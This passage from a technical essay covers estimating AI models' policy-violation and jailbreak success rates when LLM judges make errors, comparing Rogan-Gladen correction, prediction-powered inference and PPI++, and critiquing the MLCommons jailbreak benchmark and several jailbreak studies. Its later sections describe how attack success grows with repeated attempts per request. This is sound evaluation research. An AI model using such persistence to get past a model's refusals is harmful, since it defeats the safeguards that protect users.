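The survey resembles an evaluation of a well-behaved model, with thousands of cases, a low reported rate and a few hundred reference labels. In such an evaluation, even with a judge whose specificity was above 99%, the evaluator could not rule out a true rate of zero.

The result can also depend heavily on the prior. The survey's researchers later added more trials of the test, 13 for specificity and 3 for sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary from trial to trial, with only a weak assumption about how much. The interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three trials were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity in the survey itself, and if the test had detected only a tenth of infections, a 1.5% positive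 rate could have meant an infection rate of about 15%. With a stronger assumption that the error rates vary little, the interval narrowed to 0.1–2.1%.

Gelman and Carpenter regard the result's dependence on the prior as unavoidable, because treating the error rates as identical in every trial is also a strong assumption, though a less visible one. That is a good reason to publish the prior with the result and to show how the interval changes under another reasonable prior.

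Flor and colleagues found that a Bayesian model's intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time and were slightly shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel intervals. Its estimates were also slightly closer to the truth than the truncated classical ones. But the test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as the model assumed, whereas real violation rates cluster near zero. The model's posterior mean is also always above zero, so averaging it over many AI models with low violation rates overstates their violation rate, just as truncation does.

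### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

The correction removes most of the bias but adds variance, since it brings in two more estimated quantities and divides by J. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, took up the question of when an evaluator should apply it. A common way to decide is to compare each estimate's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance variation in one figure:

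typical error = √(bias² + variance).

The table applies this to the constructed rater, with 2,000 responses, 200 known violations and 400 known acceptable responses.

| True rate | Typical error of the raw rate | Typical error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 5.1 points | 2.2 points |

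The raw rate is more accurate than the corrected rate only when the true rate is between about 18% and 33%, around the rater's break-even rate of 25%. In that range the correction has little bias to remove and mostly adds noise. An evaluator doesn't know the true rate, but a corrected estimate of 1.9% with an upper limit under 5% is clearly outside that range.

The number of reference labels also matters. At a true rate of 1.9%, the raw rate has a smaller typical error than the corrected rate if the calibration set contains fewer than about 35 acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected rate has the smaller bias after only a few dozen reference labels, even for a judge that is right 60% of the time. Their proof does not cover variance, which is the larger problem at such sample sizes. An evaluator with only about 30 reference labels would do better to report the raw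 rate with the counts of the rater's mistakes, and to collect more labels before correcting the rate.

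## Is there a better way to use a small set of reference labels?

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses reference labels to measure two error rates and then divides by J, which magnifies the uncertainty in the estimate. If experts can label a random sample of the responses under test, the evaluator can instead measure the difference between the judge's violation rate and the experts' on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's rate on all the responses.

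### The judge's average plus the mean gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For averages, survey statisticians had long used the same sum under the name "difference estimator". Applied to violations, it is

estimated rate = judge's rate on the large set + (reference rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample.

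Suppose the constructed rater is a judge that labels 10,500 responses, 10% of which are violations. Experts label a random 500 of them, and the judge flags 1,300 of the other 10,000, or 13%. The labels on the 500 are as follows.

| | Experts: violation | Experts: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 46 | 24 | 70 |
| Judge passed | 8 | 422 | 430 |
| Total | 54 | 446 | 500 |

On this sample, the experts' rate is 10.8% and the judge's is 14%, a gap of −3.2 points. Adding this gap to 13% gives an estimate of 9.8%.

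The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, because the gap in a random sample is on average the same as the gap in the full set. A bad judge only widens the margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the gap / labelled responses + variance of the judge's labels / other responses).

For a single response, the gap is zero if the judge and the experts agree, and plus or minus one if they disagree. With 32 disagreements in 500 responses, the margin is 2.3 points. Using only the experts' 500 labels would give a margin of 2.7 points.

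### A weight on the judge's labels

The same sum can start from the experts' figure: 10.8% + (13% − 14%). The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the other responses, so the sample probably contains more violations than usual, and the method lowers the estimate by a full point. That is too much, because some of the extra flags are probably false. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the adjustment by a weight:

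estimated rate = reference rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample).

At a weight of one, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. At zero, it is the experts' estimate and the judge has no influence.

When judge labels are plentiful, the best weight is the share of violations among flagged responses minus the share among passed ones. In the sample these shares are 66% and 1.9%, which gives 0.64, and a small adjustment for the size of the large set lowers this to 0.61. With that weight, the estimate is 10.2%, plus or minus 1.9 points. If the judge flagged responses at random, the two shares would be about equal and the weight close to zero, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

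The weight matters most when violations are rare. The next table shows how many randomly sampled reference labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 reference labels used alone. The counts are calculated for the constructed rater, assuming unlimited judge labels.

| True rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,600 | 4,900 | 880 |
| 10% | 960 | 660 | 490 |
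| 50% | 550 | 390 | 350 |

At a true rate of 1%, the unweighted method is much worse than ignoring the judge, because nearly all disagreements are false flags, which add more noise than the judge removes. The best weight at this rate is only about 0.14.

PPI++ gains from a judge according to the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that applies to PPI++ in large samples:

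variance = variance of reference labels alone × (1 − share of responses with only a judge's label × correlation²).

Judges can rank differently by correlation than by J. The two Meta judges that Collot and colleagues tested have J values of 0.61 and 0.49, but both have a squared correlation of about 0.18, so they would save about the same number of reference labels. With 100,000 labels from the first judge and 1,000 random reference labels, PPI++ would give a margin of 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the reference labels alone and 3.6 for Rogan-Gladen.

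Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the required reference labels by more than half. A model that breaks a policy 1% of the time behaves correctly 99% of the time, so a judge would have to label more than 99% of its responses correctly to save more than half. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than this limit.

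### The comparison with Rogan-Gladen

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches and added an estimator based on the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation changes an estimate. The efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples.

The estimator replaces each judge label with the estimated probability that the response is a violation. In the example, 46 of the 70 flagged responses in the sample were violations, so each flag counts as 0.66 of a violation. Only 8 of the 430 passed responses were violations, so each pass counts as 0.019. The judge flagged 1,370 of all 10,500 responses and passed 9,130, which gives about 900 + 170 = 1,070 violations, or 10.2%. PPI++ gives the same estimate, and Chen and colleagues prove that the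 two methods are equivalent in large samples when there are only two labels. They also prove that even unweighted prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance.

Their simulations used 2,000 responses, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivities and specificities of 60%, 70% or 80%. The reference labels covered a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. Across 1,000 repeats of each setting, the 90% intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about 90% of the time, while intervals around the judge's raw rate often missed it. Intervals from PPI++ and the new estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than those from unweighted prediction-powered inference. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

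Rogan-Gladen performs worst when there are few reference labels. With 20 reference labels and a true rate near 10%, the sample contains only two or three violations, so the estimated sensitivity is typically off by about 30 percentage points. The simulations did not include true rates below 10%.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with estimated J values from 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 trials, they used a random tenth of the human votes as reference labels.

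| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 27–30 points | About 90% |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

The raw judge rates were unreliable. Intervals around the raw rate never contained the true win rate when GPT-4o mini compared Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or when either judge compared Claude with Qwen3.

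The experiment has no baseline that uses the reference labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels. With that many labels, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, which is narrower than any interval in the table. The comparison therefore shows that PPI++ uses a weak judge much better than Rogan-Gladen does, but it does not show that an evaluator should use such a judge.

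### When there are too few labels to set the weight

The original claim for PPI++ was that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only when the labelled sample is large. The evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same scarce labels, and errors in the weight add variance. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the reference labels alone only if

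correlation > 1 / √(number of reference labels − 2).

With 20 labels, the threshold is 0.24, and with 50 it is 0.14. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels, but it may explain why the Chatbot Arena judges helped so little. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, J was 0.14. When the win rate is near 50%, that gives a correlation of about 0.14, just below the threshold of 0.15 for 45 labels.

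Choosing the weight and computing the margin from the same labels also makes the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy called cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the labels in half, uses each half to set the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting raises the threshold to 0.21 with 50 labels.

Rare violations cause a more basic failure. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 50 responses contains no violations 60% of the time. The estimated weight, the estimated rate and its margin of error are then all zero, which wrongly suggests certainty that the model never commits violations. In that case, an evaluator should report an exact binomial interval, which runs from 0 to about 7% for no violations in 50 responses.

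The evaluator must also finalize the judge before looking at the reference labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the data used for the estimate. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 500 expert labels, the gap between judge and experts will be smaller on those labels than elsewhere, and the estimate will keep part of the judge's bias.

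### What each method assumes

According to the lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, calibration on a small batch of trusted labels is "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates. Which method to use depends largely on where the reference labels come from.

| | Prediction-powered inference and PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|
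| Source of the reference labels | A random sample of the responses being measured | Any responses on which the judge errs at the same rates |
| Share of violations among them | Must match the responses being measured, apart from chance | Can be anything, so the evaluator can add known violations |
| The judge's error rates | Can be anything | Must carry over from the calibration set |
| Measuring another model | Needs new reference labels | Can reuse the old ones |

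Breaking the first assumption can cause a larger error than using a poor judge. Suppose the evaluator in the example had used a ready-made calibration set in which half the responses were violations. The judge would flag 45% of that set, so the gap would be +5 points and prediction-powered inference would estimate 18%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 10% from the same set.

Conversely, if raters falsely flag the new model's acceptable responses twice as often as those in the calibration set, Rogan-Gladen would estimate 15.6% when the true rate is 10%. A fresh random sample would contain the extra false flags in the right proportion, and prediction-powered inference would correct for them.

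### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Chen and colleagues also tested maximum likelihood, the principle behind the Dawid-Skene model, on the expert-labelled and judge-only responses together. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++. Shen and colleagues add limits on the judge's two error rates, so that an unlucky small sample cannot produce implausible estimates of them. Their method uses a range for each error rate instead of requiring its exact value, but it still needs reference labels for some of the responses being measured.

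The ranges come from the reference labels. For the 500 labels in the example, the method would allow a sensitivity between about 78% and 89% and a false-positive rate between about 4.4% and 6.8%. These are 75% intervals, deliberately narrower than the usual 95%. The unrestricted fit has a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 5.0%. Both are within the ranges, so the estimate stays at 10.2%. The limits matter only when the unrestricted fit falls outside them, which is more likely with few labels.

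This may be why the gains are modest. When Shen and colleagues estimated the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, their mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. The reduction was similar when they estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the error in the unsafe-response estimate by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

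Wrong limits introduce a bias that more data does not remove. Shen and colleagues show that when violations are rare, nearly all of this bias comes from the false-positive rate. If an evaluator fixed this rate at 4% when it was really 5%, a true violation rate of 1% would appear as about 2.2%, even with unlimited judge labels.

### Calibrating every judge or picking a few

An evaluator with several judges must also decide whether to use the reference labels on all of them. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping every judge instead of following the common approach of keeping only the most accurate ones. If the evaluator knows each judge's reliability, an extra judge can never make the best possible prediction worse, and a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse the less accurate judge's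 labels.

Li tested this on four benchmarks in which panels of 38 to 174 judges pick the better of two responses. The score was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. With the raw votes, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the three best judges picked the right response 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After a rescaling step fitted to 20 or more reference labels, the full panel had the lower loss in almost every comparison. On one benchmark, it reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five best judges needed more than 300.

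However, the rescaled results look too good. On JudgeBench, rescaling raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The rescaling step sees only one score per pair and should not be able to correct nearly a third of the answers. The data may have coded the right answer the same way for almost every pair, so that the fitted step learned to give that answer regardless of the votes. Until someone rules this out, the experiment is weak evidence for keeping every judge. It also measures the accuracy of predictions about single items, not the accuracy of an estimated rate.

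When violations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure each judge's sensitivity. It is safer to combine the judges' labels into one with a rule chosen in advance and apply PPI++ to the result.

Judges also differ in price and in how much their labels overlap. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a way to divide a budget among several judges, favouring cheap ones when the budget is small and more accurate ones as it grows. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a policy for deciding which judges to call on a limited budget. The policy has to account for judges that would add nothing to the labels already collected.

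### Choosing a method

If experts can label a random sample of the new model's responses, the evaluator should first compute the violation rate from those labels alone, then check whether PPI++ narrows the margin of error. Cross-fitting keeps that check valid. With 1,000 expert labels and a true rate of 10%, adding the constructed rater is worth about 1,000 more expert labels, so using it is clearly sensible. At a true rate of 1%, it is worth only about 130. If building and running the judge costs more than 130 expert labels, the evaluator should pay for more expert labels instead.

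With fewer than about 50 reference labels, the evaluator should use them alone unless earlier tests have shown that the judge is strong. A judge can still help find violations to study, even if its labels are not used in the estimate.

Rogan-Gladen remains useful when fresh labels are unavailable or too expensive. A developer comparing ten versions of a model would need 5,000 expert labels to give each version its own random sample of 500, but could correct the estimates for all ten with one calibration set of 600. This approach depends on the judge having the same error rates on every version.

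## Do error rates measured on one set of responses hold for another?

One calibration set can work for many models if the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Such a judge flags every violation with one probability and every acceptable response with another, lower probability, regardless of the response's topic or which model wrote it.

### A change in the true rate does no harm

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid if the calibration set and the new responses differ only in their share of violations. Sensitivity is calculated only from violations and the false-positive rate only from acceptable responses, so adding more of either kind does not change either rate on average.

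In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate of the new responses at 50% and varied the calibration set's true rate from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. Prediction-powered inference and two other methods that use reference labels were biased whenever the two rates differed.

One of those methods counts each flag and each pass as a fraction of a violation, like the efficient estimator in the previous section. If half of the responses in the calibration set are violations, 94% of the constructed rater's flags and 14% of its passes are violations. In a new set with a true rate of 10%, the rater flags 13% of responses, and the method estimates a violation rate of 0.13 × 0.94 + 0.87 × 0.14, or about 24%.

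### Why errors seldom depend only on the label

A rater's false-positive rate depends on how many of the acceptable responses look like violations. In the earlier example, these misleading responses made up 5% of acceptable responses but received four fifths of the rater's false flags. If they make up 10% of a new model's acceptable responses, the same rater's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.9%. If they make up 1%, it falls to 1.8%.

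The old error rates then give wrong corrections. At a true rate of 1%, the first model's corrected rate would be 5.9% and the second's would be −2.9%, even though the judge, its prompt and the policy haven't changed.

Lee and colleagues mention that response length and style can influence a judge apart from the true label. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, using them to correct the estimate within each group, and averaging the results weighted by each group's share of the new set.

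A judge might wrongly flag 2% of short acceptable responses and 8% of long ones, and catch 85% of violations of either length. On a calibration set with equal numbers of both, its false-positive rate would be 5%. If 90% of a new model's responses are long and its true violation rate is 1%, correcting with the pooled 5% gives an estimate of 4.0%, while correcting each group separately gives 1%. Correcting separately requires enough reference labels in every group and helps only with features the evaluator recorded.

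### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A benchmark published in October 2026 by MLCommons, an industry consortium, shows how far error rates can fail to carry over from one set of responses to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. A panel of language models judged whether each response treated the harm as acceptable or gave practical help with it. The panel labelled 11.08% of the responses to plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks.

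Maple and colleagues measured the panel's errors on 859 human-labelled responses from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. Compared with these labels, the panel missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's own responses. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and violations even more often, will flag at least 37.9% of any large set. With a J of 0.457, the Rogan-Gladen correction turns observed rates of 11.08% and 18.65% into −59% and −42%. Maple and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures.

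The finer breakdowns also conflict with a false-positive rate of 37.9%. The highest average for any type of attack was 35.7%, and the highest for any category of harm was 22.7%. The panel flagged only 3 of 192 responses (1.56%) to plain requests about violent crime. At a false-positive rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every response had been safe.

The panel's false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the human-labelled set. If the panel was better than chance, its rate on the benchmark was at most about 11% on plain requests and 19% on jailbreaks. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. Even if only 100 of the 859 human-labelled responses were safe, a simple 95% interval around the 37.9% rate measured on them would extend down only to about 28%. The real interval is wider, though, because the responses come from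 just 15 prompts.

The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge. They came from jailbreak attempts, which helps explain the conflict with the plain requests but not the one with the jailbreaks. The set may also have contained few outright refusals, which are easy to label. The 859 responses may have been selected from a larger pool, since fifteen prompts, ten attacks and twelve models allow 1,800 combinations. If the panel never flagged an outright refusal but flagged 37.9% of other safe responses, refusals would have to make up at least 71% of the safe responses to plain requests and at least 51% of those to jailbreaks to explain both conflicts. Those shares are believable, because MLCommons had favoured prompts that most models answered safely in an earlier screening.

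The conflict would disappear if 37.9% were the share of flags that were wrong, but Maple and colleagues explicitly describe it as a share of safe responses. The reliance on one reviewer doesn't explain the conflict either. The formula for the reported rate holds for whatever labels the evaluator treats as the truth, so a mistaken reviewer would produce impossible rates only if the panel's errors also differed between the two sets.

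Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates are above their target. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging responses to jailbreaks, especially encoded or fictional ones, and to tuning the panel to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false flags. They warn that the unsafe rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates", and they left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the panel. They also did not publish each model's results for individual types of harm, because any margins of error they could report would have covered only sampling error. For the next version, they plan to collect a larger set of human labels from a wider range of models, because they found that the labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it.

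The errors also make it hard to interpret the benchmark's main finding, the rise of 7.57 points under attack. If the panel's error rates were the same on both sets of responses (J = 0.457), the true rise would be about 17 points. But if responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, the panel probably flags more of the safe ones. A false-positive rate about 8 points higher under attack would account for the whole rise even if the models' behaviour hadn't changed.

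### Differences shrink, and ratios shrink more

When a judge makes errors equally often on two models, the difference between the models' reported rates is smaller than the true difference, as an earlier section showed, and the ratio usually shrinks more. With the constructed rater, true rates of 1% and 4% become reported rates of 5.8% and 8.2%. The difference falls from 3 points to 2.4, while the ratio falls from 4 to 1.4, because the 5% false-positive rate adds almost the same amount to both reported rates.

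If a judge misses the same share of violations in both sets, the difference between the measured rates shrinks but their ratio stays the same. A judge that catches half of all violations and never flags an acceptable response would report true rates of 1% and 4% as 0.5% and 2%, which halves the difference and keeps the ratio at 4. Dividing one rate by the other therefore cancels shared misses, while subtracting cancels shared false flags.

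MLCommons grades a model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only "Excellent" depends on an absolute rate, 0.1% or less. The next table applies these grades to the constructed rater's reports, with a reference model whose true rate is 2%.

| Model's true rate | Ratio to the reference | Deserved grade | Reported rate | Reported ratio | Grade received |
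|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 5.0% | 0.76 | Good |
| 1% | 0.5 | Very Good | 5.8% | 0.88 | Good |
| 5% | 2.5 | Fair | 9.0% | 1.36 | Good |
| 6% | 3 | Poor | 9.8% | 1.48 | Good |
| 10% | 5 | Poor | 13.0% | 1.97 | Fair |
| 20% | 10 | Poor | 21.0% | 3.18 | Poor |

A model that never breaks the policy and one that breaks it three times as often as the reference both get "Good". With MLCommons's published error rates, no model could be graded "Poor", because a model that always broke the policy would have a reported violation rate of 83.6%, only 2.2 times the 37.9% reported for a model that never did.

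Maple and colleagues argue that the panel is stable enough for relative grading, and that comparison with a reference model absorbs part of the error common to all models. Dividing by the reference model's rate does cancel shared misses, but it does not cancel false flags. They tuned the panel to make few misses and accepted more false flags in return. How much the false flags narrowed the differences between the actual grades depends on the panel's false-positive rate on the benchmark, which is unknown.

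An evaluator could correct both rates before dividing them, but the ratio is unreliable when the corrected rate in the denominator is near zero. The worked example in the section on the Rogan-Gladen correction gave a corrected rate of 1.9% plus or minus 2.9 points. That range includes zero, so dividing by the rate could give almost any ratio. When violations are rare, subtracting one rate from the other is safer.

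### One judge, two models

Rater errors can distort the measured violation rates but still leave the models in the right order if the error rates are the same for every model. If they differ from model to model, the order can be wrong too.

Fiedler found such a case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because it marked 25% of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, compared with 1% of Qwen's.

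Gemma was the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against Qwen's 71.8%, but the judge's raw scores were 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen. Fiedler then imitated a common shortcut, in which a developer already has reference labels for an established model (here Qwen) and uses the judge's error rates on that model to correct a new model's score. The correction made the mistake worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points) when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

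The size of the mistake follows from a formula of Fiedler's. With violations (here, wrong answers) as the positive label, it becomes

bias = (true rate × sensitivity gap + (1 − true rate) × false-positive gap) / J.

Each gap is the judge's rate on the new model minus its rate on the reference model, which supplied the reference labels. J is measured on the reference model. In the biology example, the correction understated Gemma's accuracy by 52 points, and the formula gives a bias of about 46 points, which is most of that error.

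When the true violation rate is 1% and J is 0.80, small changes in the false-positive rate matter more than large changes in the share of violations the judge catches. If that share is 20 points lower for the new model, the corrected rate comes out 0.25 points too low, while a false-positive rate one point higher makes it 1.2 points too high.

Fiedler also tried both methods with separate reference labels for each model. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference was then close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the difference at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true value of 4.8.

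These are exam questions, not policy labels, and a J of 0.09 is much lower than the 0.49 to 0.88 that earlier sections gave for safety judges. A higher J magnifies the bias less. But judges of refusals can also err more on some models than on others, and the same reversal could happen with safety policies.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing error rates between the models, but sharing isn't necessarily safe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

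Comparing J values also misses some differences in error rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both produce harmful responses to 50% of attacks. A judge labels 80% of responses correctly on each system, but its labels give violation rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable responses on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. J is 0.60 on both. Correcting the second system's violation rate with error rates from the first would give 73% instead of 50%. An evaluator should therefore compare false-positive and false-negative rates separately, and especially the false-positive rates if violations are rare.

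Chouldechova and colleagues found signs in published work that a judge's error rates differ between models. The developers of one attack noticed that two of their judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge disagreed about which of two models was safer. The rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and each type of attack.

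To check whether two models share a false-positive rate when both rates are near 5%, an evaluator needs about 3,600 responses known to be acceptable from each model to measure the difference to within one percentage point. With that many labels, the evaluator can estimate each model's rate separately and doesn't need to pool labels across models.

### Judges on responses to attacks

Developers usually validate a judge on standard test sets before they use it on responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published safety judges on 6,642 human-labeled responses. The responses came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, one of which just repeated the plain request. The researchers then drew a smaller set in which half the responses from every combination of model and attack were harmful.

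On a balanced set, J equals twice the accuracy minus one. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so its J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. Changing the threshold at which a judge flags a response did not solve the problem, because the scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

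These results are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. To save on labelling, the researchers showed human annotators only responses that another judge, a version of StrongReject, had already flagged. The annotators considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The harmless responses are therefore all ones that a judge had wrongly flagged, and outright refusals, which any judge would pass, are mostly missing. If such wrongly flagged responses made up 5% of all harmless ones, a judge that flagged half of them and none of the others would have a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The error rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* apply to hard cases, and a correction that used them for all of a model's responses would be wrong for the same reason as in the MLCommons benchmark.

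The researchers also tried to make judging more reliable by keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes a better test of attacks, but the test now measures the success rate only on requests that are easy to judge, and that rate may not hold for the others. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them.

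### Multiplying by precision

The study corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

The multiplication removes the false flags but leaves out the violations that the judge missed:

reported rate × precision = true rate × sensitivity.

The constructed rater flags 13% of responses when the true violation rate is 10%. Only 65% of its flags are right, so the violations it catches make up about 8.5% of all responses. To recover the true rate, the evaluator must also divide by the rater's sensitivity, 0.85. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not estimate the first judge's sensitivity, because nobody labelled the responses that judge passed. If the judge missed more harmful responses to one attack than to another, the corrected ranking of the attacks could still be wrong.

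Precision carries over less well than sensitivity and specificity because it changes with the true violation rate. On a set in which half the responses are violations, the constructed rater's precision is 94%. If a new model's true rate is 1%, the rater flags 5.8% of its responses, and multiplying 5.8% by 94% gives 5.5%. The evaluator needs a new precision estimate from the model being evaluated, on the same kind of prompt.

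### Counting a request if any response is flagged

Many studies of jailbreaks make several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. The number of attempts then changes the quantity that the success rate measures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

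Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper drew 392 responses per request for its own method and one for the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Either measure can be useful, since a persistent attacker will try more than once, but comparing one with the other gives little evidence about which method is better.

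Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat each unmodified harmful request 50 times, at a setting that makes its responses vary widely. The judge flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

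Judge errors accumulate in the same way, because each extra response is another chance for a false flag. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. The constructed rater has a higher false-positive rate, so its figures rise faster.

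| Attempts per request | True share of requests with a violation, if 1% of responses are violations | Reported share | Reported share if no response is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 95.0% | 92.3% |

After 50 attempts, the rater can hardly distinguish a model that breaks the policy in 1% of its responses from one that never does.

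The table assumes that false flags are independent across attempts. But a judge that misreads one response to a request will probably misread others, so the errors fall on fewer requests. If the misleading responses in the earlier example all came from the same 5% of requests, the rater would wrongly count about 15% of requests after ten attempts, not 40%.

An evaluator who knows only the judge's error rate on single responses can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the complete procedure, including how it selects and combines responses. Experts would read all the responses to a sample of requests and record whether any is a violation, and the evaluator would compare that record with the procedure's result for each request. The resulting error rates apply only to the number of attempts per request used in the validation,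 so rates measured with ten attempts cannot correct a test that uses fifty.

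## How can very rare violations be counted in real use?

In ordinary use, a model may break a policy once in a thousand responses or once in a hundred thousand. At such rates, even a good judge can flag more acceptable responses than violations, and evaluators can seldom measure the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough to subtract the false flags. They can estimate the violation rate better by having people review samples of both the flagged and unflagged responses.

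### When false flags outnumber violations

Suppose a judge flags none of 500 responses known to be acceptable. Its false-positive rate could still be 0.6%, because a judge with that rate has a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If the judge then flags 0.2% of a new model's responses, all of those flags could be false. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates a violation rate of zero if the false-positive rate is 0.2%, and at least 0.2% if the false-positive rate is zero. Both false-positive rates are consistent with the judge's result on the 500 acceptable responses.

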